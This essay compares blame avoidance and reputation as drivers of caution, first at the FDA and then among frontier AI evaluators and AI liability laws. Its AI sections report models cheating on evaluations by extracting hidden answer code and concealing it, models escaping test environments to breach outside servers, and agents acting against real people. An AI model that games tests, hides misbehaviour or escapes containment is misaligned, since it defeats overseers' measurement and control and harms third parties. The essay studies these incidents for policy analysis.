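AIDS patients in the 1980s knew they would be among the victims of delay, because they had no effective treatment, expected to die, and could name the drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988 activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters and accused it of blocking promising treatments. One senior official later described the criticism as "you can protect people to death", and said AIDS patients had made the agency aware of it.

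The dates suggest that the protest did not force a slow agency to hurry. Davis and Abraham point out that the FDA had already reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in three and a half months, based on one trial with 281 patients. It had also helped to distribute the drug to more than 4,800 people before approval. At the time of the protest, the FDA had no pending applications for new AIDS drugs to delay.

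Davis and Abraham give drug companies and the Reagan administration more of the credit, or blame, for faster drug approvals. In 1985 the FDA reduced the trial data companies had to submit for all new drugs, not only urgent ones. It approved more than half of that year's innovative drugs in December, presumably because officials wanted a good total for the year. British and Swedish regulators more than halved their processing times between 1989 and 1993, and Davis and Abraham found no evidence that patients had demanded it.

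They accept that the AIDS crisis shaped some of the new rules, especially on access to drugs before approval. But companies then widened those rules. In 1992 the FDA began to allow approvals based on indirect measures, such as immune cell counts, that were "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The agency had wanted to limit this to life-threatening diseases with no other treatment. A former FDA chief of staff said that companies lobbied to add "serious" illnesses and gave Alzheimer's disease as an example.

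This account weakens the claim that patients alone reversed the pressure, but it doesn't support the thalidomide argument. Companies, like patients, can complain about delay, and neither group had to find nameless victims to do so. Protesters probably also made it harder for opponents of deregulation to argue that delay protected patients.

Money also explains much of the speed. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and use them to hire reviewers, in return for meeting speed targets. Between 1993 and 2008 the median FDA review fell from 13.9 months to 6 for urgent drugs and from 27.2 to 13 for others. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. Budget size seemed to matter much more than whether companies paid for it. The targets also affected behaviour directly. Carpenter,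 Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that decisions piled up just before the deadlines.

The pressure shifted again in 2004, when Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Companies soon complained that a frightened FDA was putting off decisions with "approvable" letters, which ask for more work before approval. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive reported 35 such letters from 2001 to 2004, and 36 from January 2006 to the time of writing. Approvals of innovative drugs fell from 36 in 2004 to between 18 and 24 in each of the next four years. These figures are consistent with accountability ping-pong, but companies may also have been submitting fewer or weaker applications. The magazine could not tell whether the FDA had raised its safety standards or was waiting for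 the criticism to pass.

### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, the first new drug for Alzheimer's disease since 2003. Biogen, the manufacturer, had stopped two large trials early because they seemed certain to fail. A later analysis found a small benefit in one and none in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway, on the grounds that it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them.

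The Alzheimer's Association, a large patient organisation, had campaigned for approval. Opponents of approval soon blamed the FDA. Three of its advisers resigned, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. In 2022 congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and criticised the FDA's dealings with Biogen. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

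The campaign may not have caused the decision. FDA staff had worked closely with Biogen, and some of them may have believed that removing amyloid would help. That belief later gained some support when lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. But the case counts against the idea that regulators always find refusal safer, because the advisers' vote would have given officials an excellent defence for refusing.

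### Telling blame avoidance from reputation

Most of these cases fit either theory. An official who fears blame and an agency that guards its reputation will both be slow when only approvals can cause a scandal, and will hurry when patients organise. But an official avoiding blame wants the loudest critics to go quiet or attack somebody else, whereas an agency protecting its reputation may put up with loud criticism, and even admit a mistake, to keep the trust of the people it depends on.

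The aducanumab decision should be informative because patients and scientists wanted different things. The FDA sided with the patients and approved the drug, losing the respect of some of its own advisers and the protection from blame that following their vote would have given it. That is hard to explain as an attempt to share responsibility in the way Hood describes. It also fits poorly with Carpenter's theory if scientific credibility is the FDA's most valuable asset. Carpenter's theory can explain the decision if patients mattered more in this case, but it could have explained a refusal just as easily. Testing it properly would require specifying in advance which audience the agency cares about most for each kind of drug.

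Leaver's method is a better test because it varies an individual's exposure to blame while the agency's reputation stays the same. Researchers could compare FDA reviewers who are about to retire with colleagues in the same office who are years from retirement. If those about to retire approve drugs more readily, personal blame matters. If everyone in the office becomes more cautious after a scandal, including those about to retire, the agency's reputation is the more likely cause.

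On the existing evidence, reputation explains the FDA's behavior somewhat better than blame avoidance does. It accounts for the differences in approval speed between diseases and for the power the agency gained from a refusal, whereas fear of another thalidomide alone would predict caution for every disease. The advantage is small because staffing and concern for the sickest patients also explain some of the differences in speed. The evidence that officials fear personal blame is mostly anecdotal. Even when Miller's supervisor worried about how it would look that "we" had approved the drug so quickly, he could have meant himself or the FDA.

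## Evaluators of frontier AI models under threat of blame

The people who test frontier AI models do a job much like a flood duty officer's. They try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, then decide how strongly to warn about it.

No one appears to have measured whether fear of blame changes what these evaluators report, so blame avoidance is only a hypothesis here. Their evidence is also often weak, which would be a reason for guarded wording even without fear of blame.

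### Who judges a model, and who could blame them

Much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. At OpenAI, staff present their results to a Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders. The group and the leaders decide whether a model has reached the High or the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework. Each level requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI publishes the decision in a "system card", a long technical document that accompanies the launch.

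Governments test models from outside the companies that develop them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is part of a government department, according to its website. A speaker on Lawfare counted ten such institutes or similar offices worldwide and said that only the European Union's AI Office was a regulator. Nonprofits such as METR also test models, often in partnership with the developers. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR runs evaluations both to understand what models can do and to try out ways for outsiders to assess them.

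| Evaluator | What it reports | Who gets the report | Who could blame it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety staff | A risk level that decides which safeguards apply | Company leaders, then the public | Victims, courts, regulators, colleagues who want to launch |
| Government institute | Test results and their limits | Developers, other public bodies, the public | Ministers, legislators, the press, developers |
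| Independent body | Measurements and reviews of risk | Developers, the public | Funders, other researchers, the press, developers |
| Testing contractor | Scores and records of each test | The developer that hired it | The developer, anyone harmed by the test |

A developer owns the model it evaluates, whereas a flood service doesn't own the river. If the model does harm, critics can blame the company for the harm as well as for failing to warn about it. An outside evaluator can point out that the developer chose to release the model. A developer's false alarms also delay its own launches and irritate its customers, while a needless flood warning mostly burdens residents. The company's safety staff may therefore expect their colleagues to blame them for false alarms and everyone else to blame them for missed dangers.

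### Results without a verdict

AISI doesn't pass or fail models. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute intended its evaluations to give early warning, not to label models "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers would still decide what to release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls the science "too nascent" for evaluations to act as a certification.

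The limits of testing are a stronger explanation than blame avoidance for why AISI doesn't call models safe. A tester who gets a model to break into a network has shown that it can do so, but a tester who fails may only have used the wrong instructions or too small a budget. Tests can therefore show that a model is dangerous far more easily than they can show that it is safe. AISI is also not a regulator, so its verdict would bind nobody. Blame avoidance would also explain the practice, because an institute that never calls a model safe can't be embarrassed when the model does harm, just as a flood service can't miss a flood in a street it has declined to forecast.

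AISI has been criticized even though it declines to certify models. In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, complained that AISI was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. The institute wanted the government to replace voluntary testing with legal powers.

Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators rarely recommend for or against a release. He thinks this will eventually damage their credibility. Suppose an evaluator publishes an alarming result, the developer releases the model anyway and nothing bad happens. Critics will say that the evaluator raised a false alarm, even if it never thought the model too dangerous to release. Leicht suggests that evaluators, or somebody who combines their findings, should make a recommendation on a scale from "don't release this at all" to "release this with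 no limitations". Outsiders could then count false alarms, which they can't do now.

AISI sometimes makes forecasts that events can contradict. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had done so. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. An institute that mainly wanted to avoid blame would have had little reason to admit that it had underestimated the models.

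The wording of the announcement is more ambiguous. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This could protect the institute from blame if a later model or a more skilled tester does better, since it has already warned of that possibility. But the description is also sensible, since AISI noted that bigger budgets, better software around the model or a human helper could all improve the results.

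Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no human defenders, the testers had switched off one of Windows' security features, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected machines sooner than AISI intended. The result is therefore a floor for what the models can do in those conditions, but not for how often they would succeed against a company with a good security team. AISI published these limits itself, but a reader who saw only the "floor" phrase might think the models could only be more dangerous than the result suggested.

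### Risk levels assigned as a precaution

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated its capability in biology as High, a level it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was taking "a precautionary approach".

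The evidence was mixed. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, every model did worse than the typical expert. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that the agent did about as well as an earlier model, o3, on questions that didn't require finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that did, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts found that the agent could substantially help people with laboratory experience, but that it also made mistakes that could set them back by months.

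OpenAI explained that each new model had been only slightly better than the last, but that small improvements could eventually push a model over the threshold without any single test showing it. This is a good argument. If a river rises two centimetres an hour, a flood officer who compares each reading only with the previous one will never find a reason to act.

The precaution also fits the threshold formula. Suppose that needless safeguards do 1 unit of harm and that releasing a dangerous model without them does 19. OpenAI should then apply the safeguards once the chance that the model is dangerous passes 5%. At a chance of 20%, it should treat the model as High but not announce that it is High. OpenAI's wording keeps the decision separate from the belief, which many warning agencies fail to do. But it doesn't give a probability, so nobody can tell whether the company acted at 5% or 50%.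 Like the vague intelligence estimates that troubled Sherman Kent, the wording will fit whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

A company might also choose this wording to protect itself. If someone used the agent to make a weapon, OpenAI could show that it had applied its strongest safeguards for biology. If nobody did, it could credit the safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), a member of its staff said that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", a reason closer to responsibility than fear. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, commended OpenAI in *Risky Business* for assigning the level without definitive evidence. A company that wanted credit from biosecurity experts would have made the same decision as one that feared blame.

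OpenAI kept the level after assigning it. It used nearly the same sentence in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025, and in February 2026 it was still treating new models as High in biology. That is reasonable if later models are at least as capable. But lowering the level would take strong evidence, and an official who lowered it would be easy to blame if something went wrong, so the level would probably persist even if the original judgment was wrong.

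### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it describes the rule OpenAI used. OpenAI had set "canary thresholds" on three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. A model had to pass all three to count as High, though passing did not prove High capability, because the tests were easier than attacking a defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability.

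Nobody can completely rule out that a model has a hidden ability, so the phrase alone would justify treating every model as High. OpenAI still judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High because it wasn't consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on the hacking puzzles and only slightly better on the web applications, at 90% against 87%. With a fixed threshold, a small gain can change the level, just as a one-centimetre rise in water can turn a Flood Alert into a Flood Warning.

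A rule written in advance can protect officials, as a completed checklist does, but it can also constrain them, because critics can check whether they followed it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model was the first that "hits" High, leaving out the uncertainty in the system card. He may just have been keeping the post short, but a bold claim about a product's abilities also helps advertise it.

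The next case came at a worse time, because in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the highest level in the framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

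Fear of blame could explain how quickly OpenAI warned. A company whose models had just attacked somebody would not want to reveal later that it had known about a more dangerous one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. But the breach also showed OpenAI that its test environments could fail, which was a good reason to warn sooner even if nobody had complained.

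Two facts support the plain reading that OpenAI worded its warning cautiously because the evidence was preliminary. OpenAI had used the same cautious wording for a year before the breach, so the scandal didn't create the habit, although officials can try to prevent blame before any scandal. The warning also came with delays to OpenAI's own work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

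OpenAI also replaced the guarded statement with a definite one 25 days later, stating in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it now believes Astra meets the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones, during which Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that escaped from a hardened web browser and took control of the computer.

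These were mostly OpenAI's own tests, but AISI's results in December support the conclusion. Zero Energy was a hardened network, and the models received only an objective. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High, failed every time. The August warning therefore looks accurate as well as defensible. But one confirmed case can't show how often OpenAI's precautionary levels are right, and nobody has settled whether ChatGPT agent met the definition of High in biology.

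### METR's three figures

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its apparent capability depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

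| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR (2026) published figures of 11, 71 and 270 hours and called none of them a robust measurement. This could be blame avoidance, since an evaluator that publishes all three can later claim that it considered whatever turns out to be true. A simpler explanation is that cheating had spoiled the measurement. A stolen answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR without data for several of its longest tasks, which are the most informative ones for a capable model.

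Other sources support the plain reading. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares METR's position with that of somebody who should doubt their scale because it shows their weight jumping from 130 pounds to 3,000 when they put on boots.

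METR could also have protected itself more easily by publishing the single figure of 11.3 hours that its usual method gave and citing the method, but it gave up that defence. It committed itself to a conclusion that could prove wrong, which an evaluator that only wanted to be vague would not do. METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

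A critic could still find a miss in the same report. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. The next month GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and in hindsight the reassurance looks poor. However, METR had said that its tests focused on what the model could do, not on what it would choose to do, and had warned that future models might learn to avoid detection.

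METR also disclosed that it depended on OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". That disclaimer limits METR's responsibility if something goes wrong, but it is also accurate, and readers would have had more reason to complain without it.

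### When the tests themselves did harm

In mid-July 2026 an evaluation caused the kind of harm that evaluators are meant to warn about. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, according to *从OpenAI到Meta的连续“失控* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible.

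Because the victim had already announced the attack, OpenAI could hardly deny that there was a problem. Hood and colleagues had suggested, based on the exam scandals, that officials skip denial when a failure is that obvious. OpenAI instead narrowed its responsibility in later statements, stressing that Astra was not involved and saying that retrospective testing suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. These points help customers decide whether to trust the public products, but they don't explain why the company ran the test without those safeguards in an environment that the models could escape. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model.

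IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Bonta is an elected politician who can win credit by assigning blame, so his count of incidents needs as much scrutiny as OpenAI's defence.

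Meta's case shows how companies can shift responsibility to a contractor. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems and altered them during a cybersecurity test. It attributed the incident to a mistake by Irregular, the firm running the test, which had left the test environment connected to the internet (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). A spokesperson said the problem was the same as one that another developer, Anthropic, had disclosed a week earlier, which made the failure look like an industry problem. Meta admitted the problem but placed the responsibility elsewhere, which matches the second stage of the retreat that Hood and colleagues described.

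Meta may have been right about the cause. All three companies' incidents reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). This would fit a fault on the vendor's side, but it would also fit a small market in which most developers hire the same specialist. Even if the vendor's misconfiguration let the model reach the internet, Meta built the model and chose who would run the test. The misconfiguration also wouldn't explain why the model attacked an organisation outside the test.

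AISI reported an incident of its own in August. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, recounts that agents in a cybersecurity test "took sustained action against real people". AISI says it had deliberately given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened access, added live monitoring, and then announced that it could resume most of its testing.

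Blame-avoidance theory does not easily explain why AISI, a public body under a minister, accepted more responsibility than Meta did. One possible reason is that AISI ran the test itself and had no contractor to blame. Another is that its authority depends on telling developers to be open about their failures. AISI described its incident as "one of several across the sector", which spreads the blame a little but is accurate.

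These incidents may change how evaluators work more than criticism of their reports does. A tester who leaves a model's safeguards on and blocks its internet access is less likely to cause another breach, but also less likely to discover what the model can do. Blame for harmful tests could therefore lead to more missed warnings, even if evaluators remain as honest as before.

### Pressures toward leniency and toward caution

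Evaluators who need a developer's cooperation have reasons to be lenient. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 got less than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September, and that in some cases OpenAI chooses which of its staff they can interview. One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable (Zvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A contractor that loses a developer's business may also lose much of its income. But Leicht describes pressures in the other direction, since frightening results get more press attention and many evaluators share funders with groups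 that campaign for AI safety. Developers can benefit from frightening results too, because a model that can hack anything sounds like a powerful product. An evaluator could therefore exaggerate what a model can do, which pleases both journalists and the developer, and still be lenient about whether the developer's safeguards work.

An evaluator's access to models can also depend on things other than its leniency. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Officials presented this as standard policy for new American models, not as a response to anything AISI had published.

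### What would show a blame motive

As with intelligence analysts, private estimates would be the strongest evidence of whether fear of blame affects warnings. OpenAI could ask each member of its Safety Advisory Group for a private probability that a model meets the definition of High, and publish the figures a year later. If the group had said "cannot rule out" when its private estimates were 2% for one model and 40% for another, and the main difference between the two cases was how much trouble the company was in, fear of blame would be a reasonable explanation. If the phrase always meant about 20%, it would just be a clumsy way of stating a threshold.

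Researchers could also compare public and confidential accounts of the same test. AISI keeps some results out of its public reports for security reasons. If officials stated a firm conclusion in the confidential version and a vague one in public, and the firm conclusion revealed nothing secret, security would not explain the difference, but blame avoidance might.

The breaches of 2026 offer a rough natural experiment. Researchers could give the same anonymous test results to safety staff at companies that had an incident and at companies that did not, and ask which risk level they would assign. If only staff at the companies with incidents had become more cautious, blame would be a likelier cause than new knowledge of how models can escape, because the whole industry learned the same facts about that. Researchers would need to account for staff at those companies knowing more about what went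 wrong.

Court cases may produce evidence sooner. Internal emails showed what WHO officials worried about during the Ebola outbreak, and California's lawyers may obtain similar records from OpenAI. The most informative records would show staff choosing a risk level and then discussing how to justify it. Any records made public would be a biased sample, though, because a prosecutor has little reason to publicise meetings in which people simply argued about the evidence.

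In some cases, accuracy is harder to check than motive, because a model with strong safeguards may do no harm whether or not it was dangerous. Evaluators could reassess old models with better tests and count how many precautionary levels they would now confirm. Developers would have to keep the old models available, and evaluators would have to pay for the testing when money is short. One tester told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that information about a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

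## Rules that decide who is blamed for failures of frontier AI

In its lawsuit, California is asking a court to blame OpenAI for a breach that has already happened. Legislators can also assign blame in advance, by deciding who must judge how dangerous a model is and who is penalized if the judgment is wrong. The people making the judgment can then estimate the consequences they would face for each kind of error.

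Suppose a developer's safety staff expect 9 units of blame for missing a dangerous ability and 3 for a false alarm that delays a launch. By the threshold formula, they will warn once the chance of danger passes 25%. A fine that adds 18 units to the blame for a miss lowers their threshold to 10%. If the company can escape the fine by showing that it followed an approved procedure, the threshold returns to 25%, and the staff gain a reason to care about the procedure.

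### Penalties for staying silent

The European Union's AI Act makes developers the first to judge the risks of their models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

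These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. If a company intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, misleads the Commission or refuses it access to a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion that hides an incident could therefore owe €600 million. A wrong prediction is not in itself a breach, so a developer that tests carefully and wrongly concludes that its model is safe may owe nothing.

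The Commission's power to withdraw models also exposes it to blame. If a model left on sale causes a disaster, critics will ask why the Commission didn't withdraw it, which they couldn't reasonably ask of the UK's AISI because it has no such power. But withdrawing a harmless model would anger the developer and its customers, who are well placed to complain. Fear of blame could therefore make the Commission either too strict or too lenient.

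Fines do not compensate victims, who would have to sue. A revised EU directive on product liability covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under it, a person injured by defective software need not prove that its maker was careless, so following a procedure is a weaker defence than in a negligence case. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal route.

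Illinois similarly discourages delay. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The Act also exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests and lets developers amend them, so a mistaken report does a developer little harm, and a developer in doubt has good reason to report.

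The Act defines an incident narrowly. In most cases the model must have contributed to a death or injury, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. This counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. If the Act had applied in July 2026, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face breach, because lawyers could have argued about whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to provoke deception.

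The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they exaggerate the risk or downplay it. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" would be hard to prosecute under this rule, whether or not the model proved dangerous. A firm statement that a model is safe carries more legal risk, though a developer can defend it with records of the evidence it had at the time. The rule therefore gives companies another reason to prefer cautious wording.

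Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue over violations of the state's frontier AI Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. At that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% or more under the EU's rules. The publicity of a state lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the penalty.

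### Auditors whom the developer chooses

From January 2028, those larger developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins describes this as the first such requirement in American law. The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the Act, not whether its models are dangerous. Each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as capable of causing a catastrophe. If a developer sets those thresholds too high but follows them, the auditor may find nothing wrong.

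Other parts of the audit make responsibility easier to trace. The auditor must assess whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of safety and given them real power. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. After a failure, investigators would know who was in charge of safety at the company and who had vouched for its controls. However, the developer may restrict what auditors copy or take away, which protects trade secrets but could leave an auditor without the notes to explain a disputed conclusion years later.

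The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids making the payment depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from one client and thinks that reporting a doubtful finding would raise the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. Reporting it would cost the auditor $400,000 on average in the next year. If staying silent has a 1% chance of leading to a scandal that costs the auditor $10 million, it would cost the auditor $100,000 on average. The scandal would have to be more than four times as likely, or as expensive, before the auditor would be better off reporting.

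*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests standard contract terms, to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and other ways of paying auditors, to make them less dependent on their clients. It also suggests a body modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they may know the problem well but also have an interest in a larger market for audits.

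California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only auditors registered under AB 1405 may check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must also describe the limits of each audit and keep their records for ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General.

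SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity when deciding whether to withdraw that status. These rules penalise misconduct but mostly not honest error. That is sensible, because an auditor that could lose its status over one mistake would have reason to criticise every developer. However, an auditor could approve controls that later fail and remain on the register if its paperwork was in order.

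California's SB 813 also limits the state's own responsibility by requiring it to announce prominently that publishing its criteria doesn't mean it endorses any AI system. Officials who feared blame would want this disclaimer, but it is also accurate, because the state won't have tested the systems.

The White House accord goes further in leaving responsibility with companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US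 AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty, so its main effect on blame may come through the directors. Once an auditor has warned a committee, its members can't plausibly claim that nobody told them. However, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as the company intended, and, as in Illinois, controls could do so and still be too weak.

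| Instrument | Who judges | Who answers for a wrong judgment | Which error it makes costlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, then the Commission | The developer, if it broke a duty; the Commission, politically | Hiding or neglecting a danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, with a yearly audit of compliance | The developer, through state penalties | Reporting an incident late |
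| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | An auditor, if the developer hires one | The auditor, for misconduct; the developer, in ordinary lawsuits | Misconduct by auditors more than either kind of error |
| White House accord | The company and an auditor it chooses | The company, mainly through its reputation | Neither, by any stated penalty |

### Certificates as a defence

In May 2025 the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025) described an early version of the bill, under which courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed private body had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of successive versions, shows that later drafts replaced the presumption with a state commission. In August 2026 the legislature dropped the commission too. The software industry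 group BSA welcomed that change and a clear statement that developers did not have to undergo audits.

A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed fewer cases than its opponents feared. It would mainly have given the certificate special weight in court. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. The wording also seems to allow a court to hold a bad audit against a developer that ignored it.

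The policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed stronger protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which would let developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. Developers certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with the models. Several private bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. A person harmed by a customer's misuse could be unable to sue a certified developer, but could presumably still sue the customer.

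The best argument for legal protection is that liability can discourage developers from assessing risks and disclosing what they find. Suppose a developer's staff estimate a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon, and the company releases it with safeguards. If somebody then makes a weapon, the victims' lawyers will show the estimate to a jury. A company that never made an estimate would have none to explain. Protecting developers that test thoroughly and share the results could remove this reason to avoid testing.

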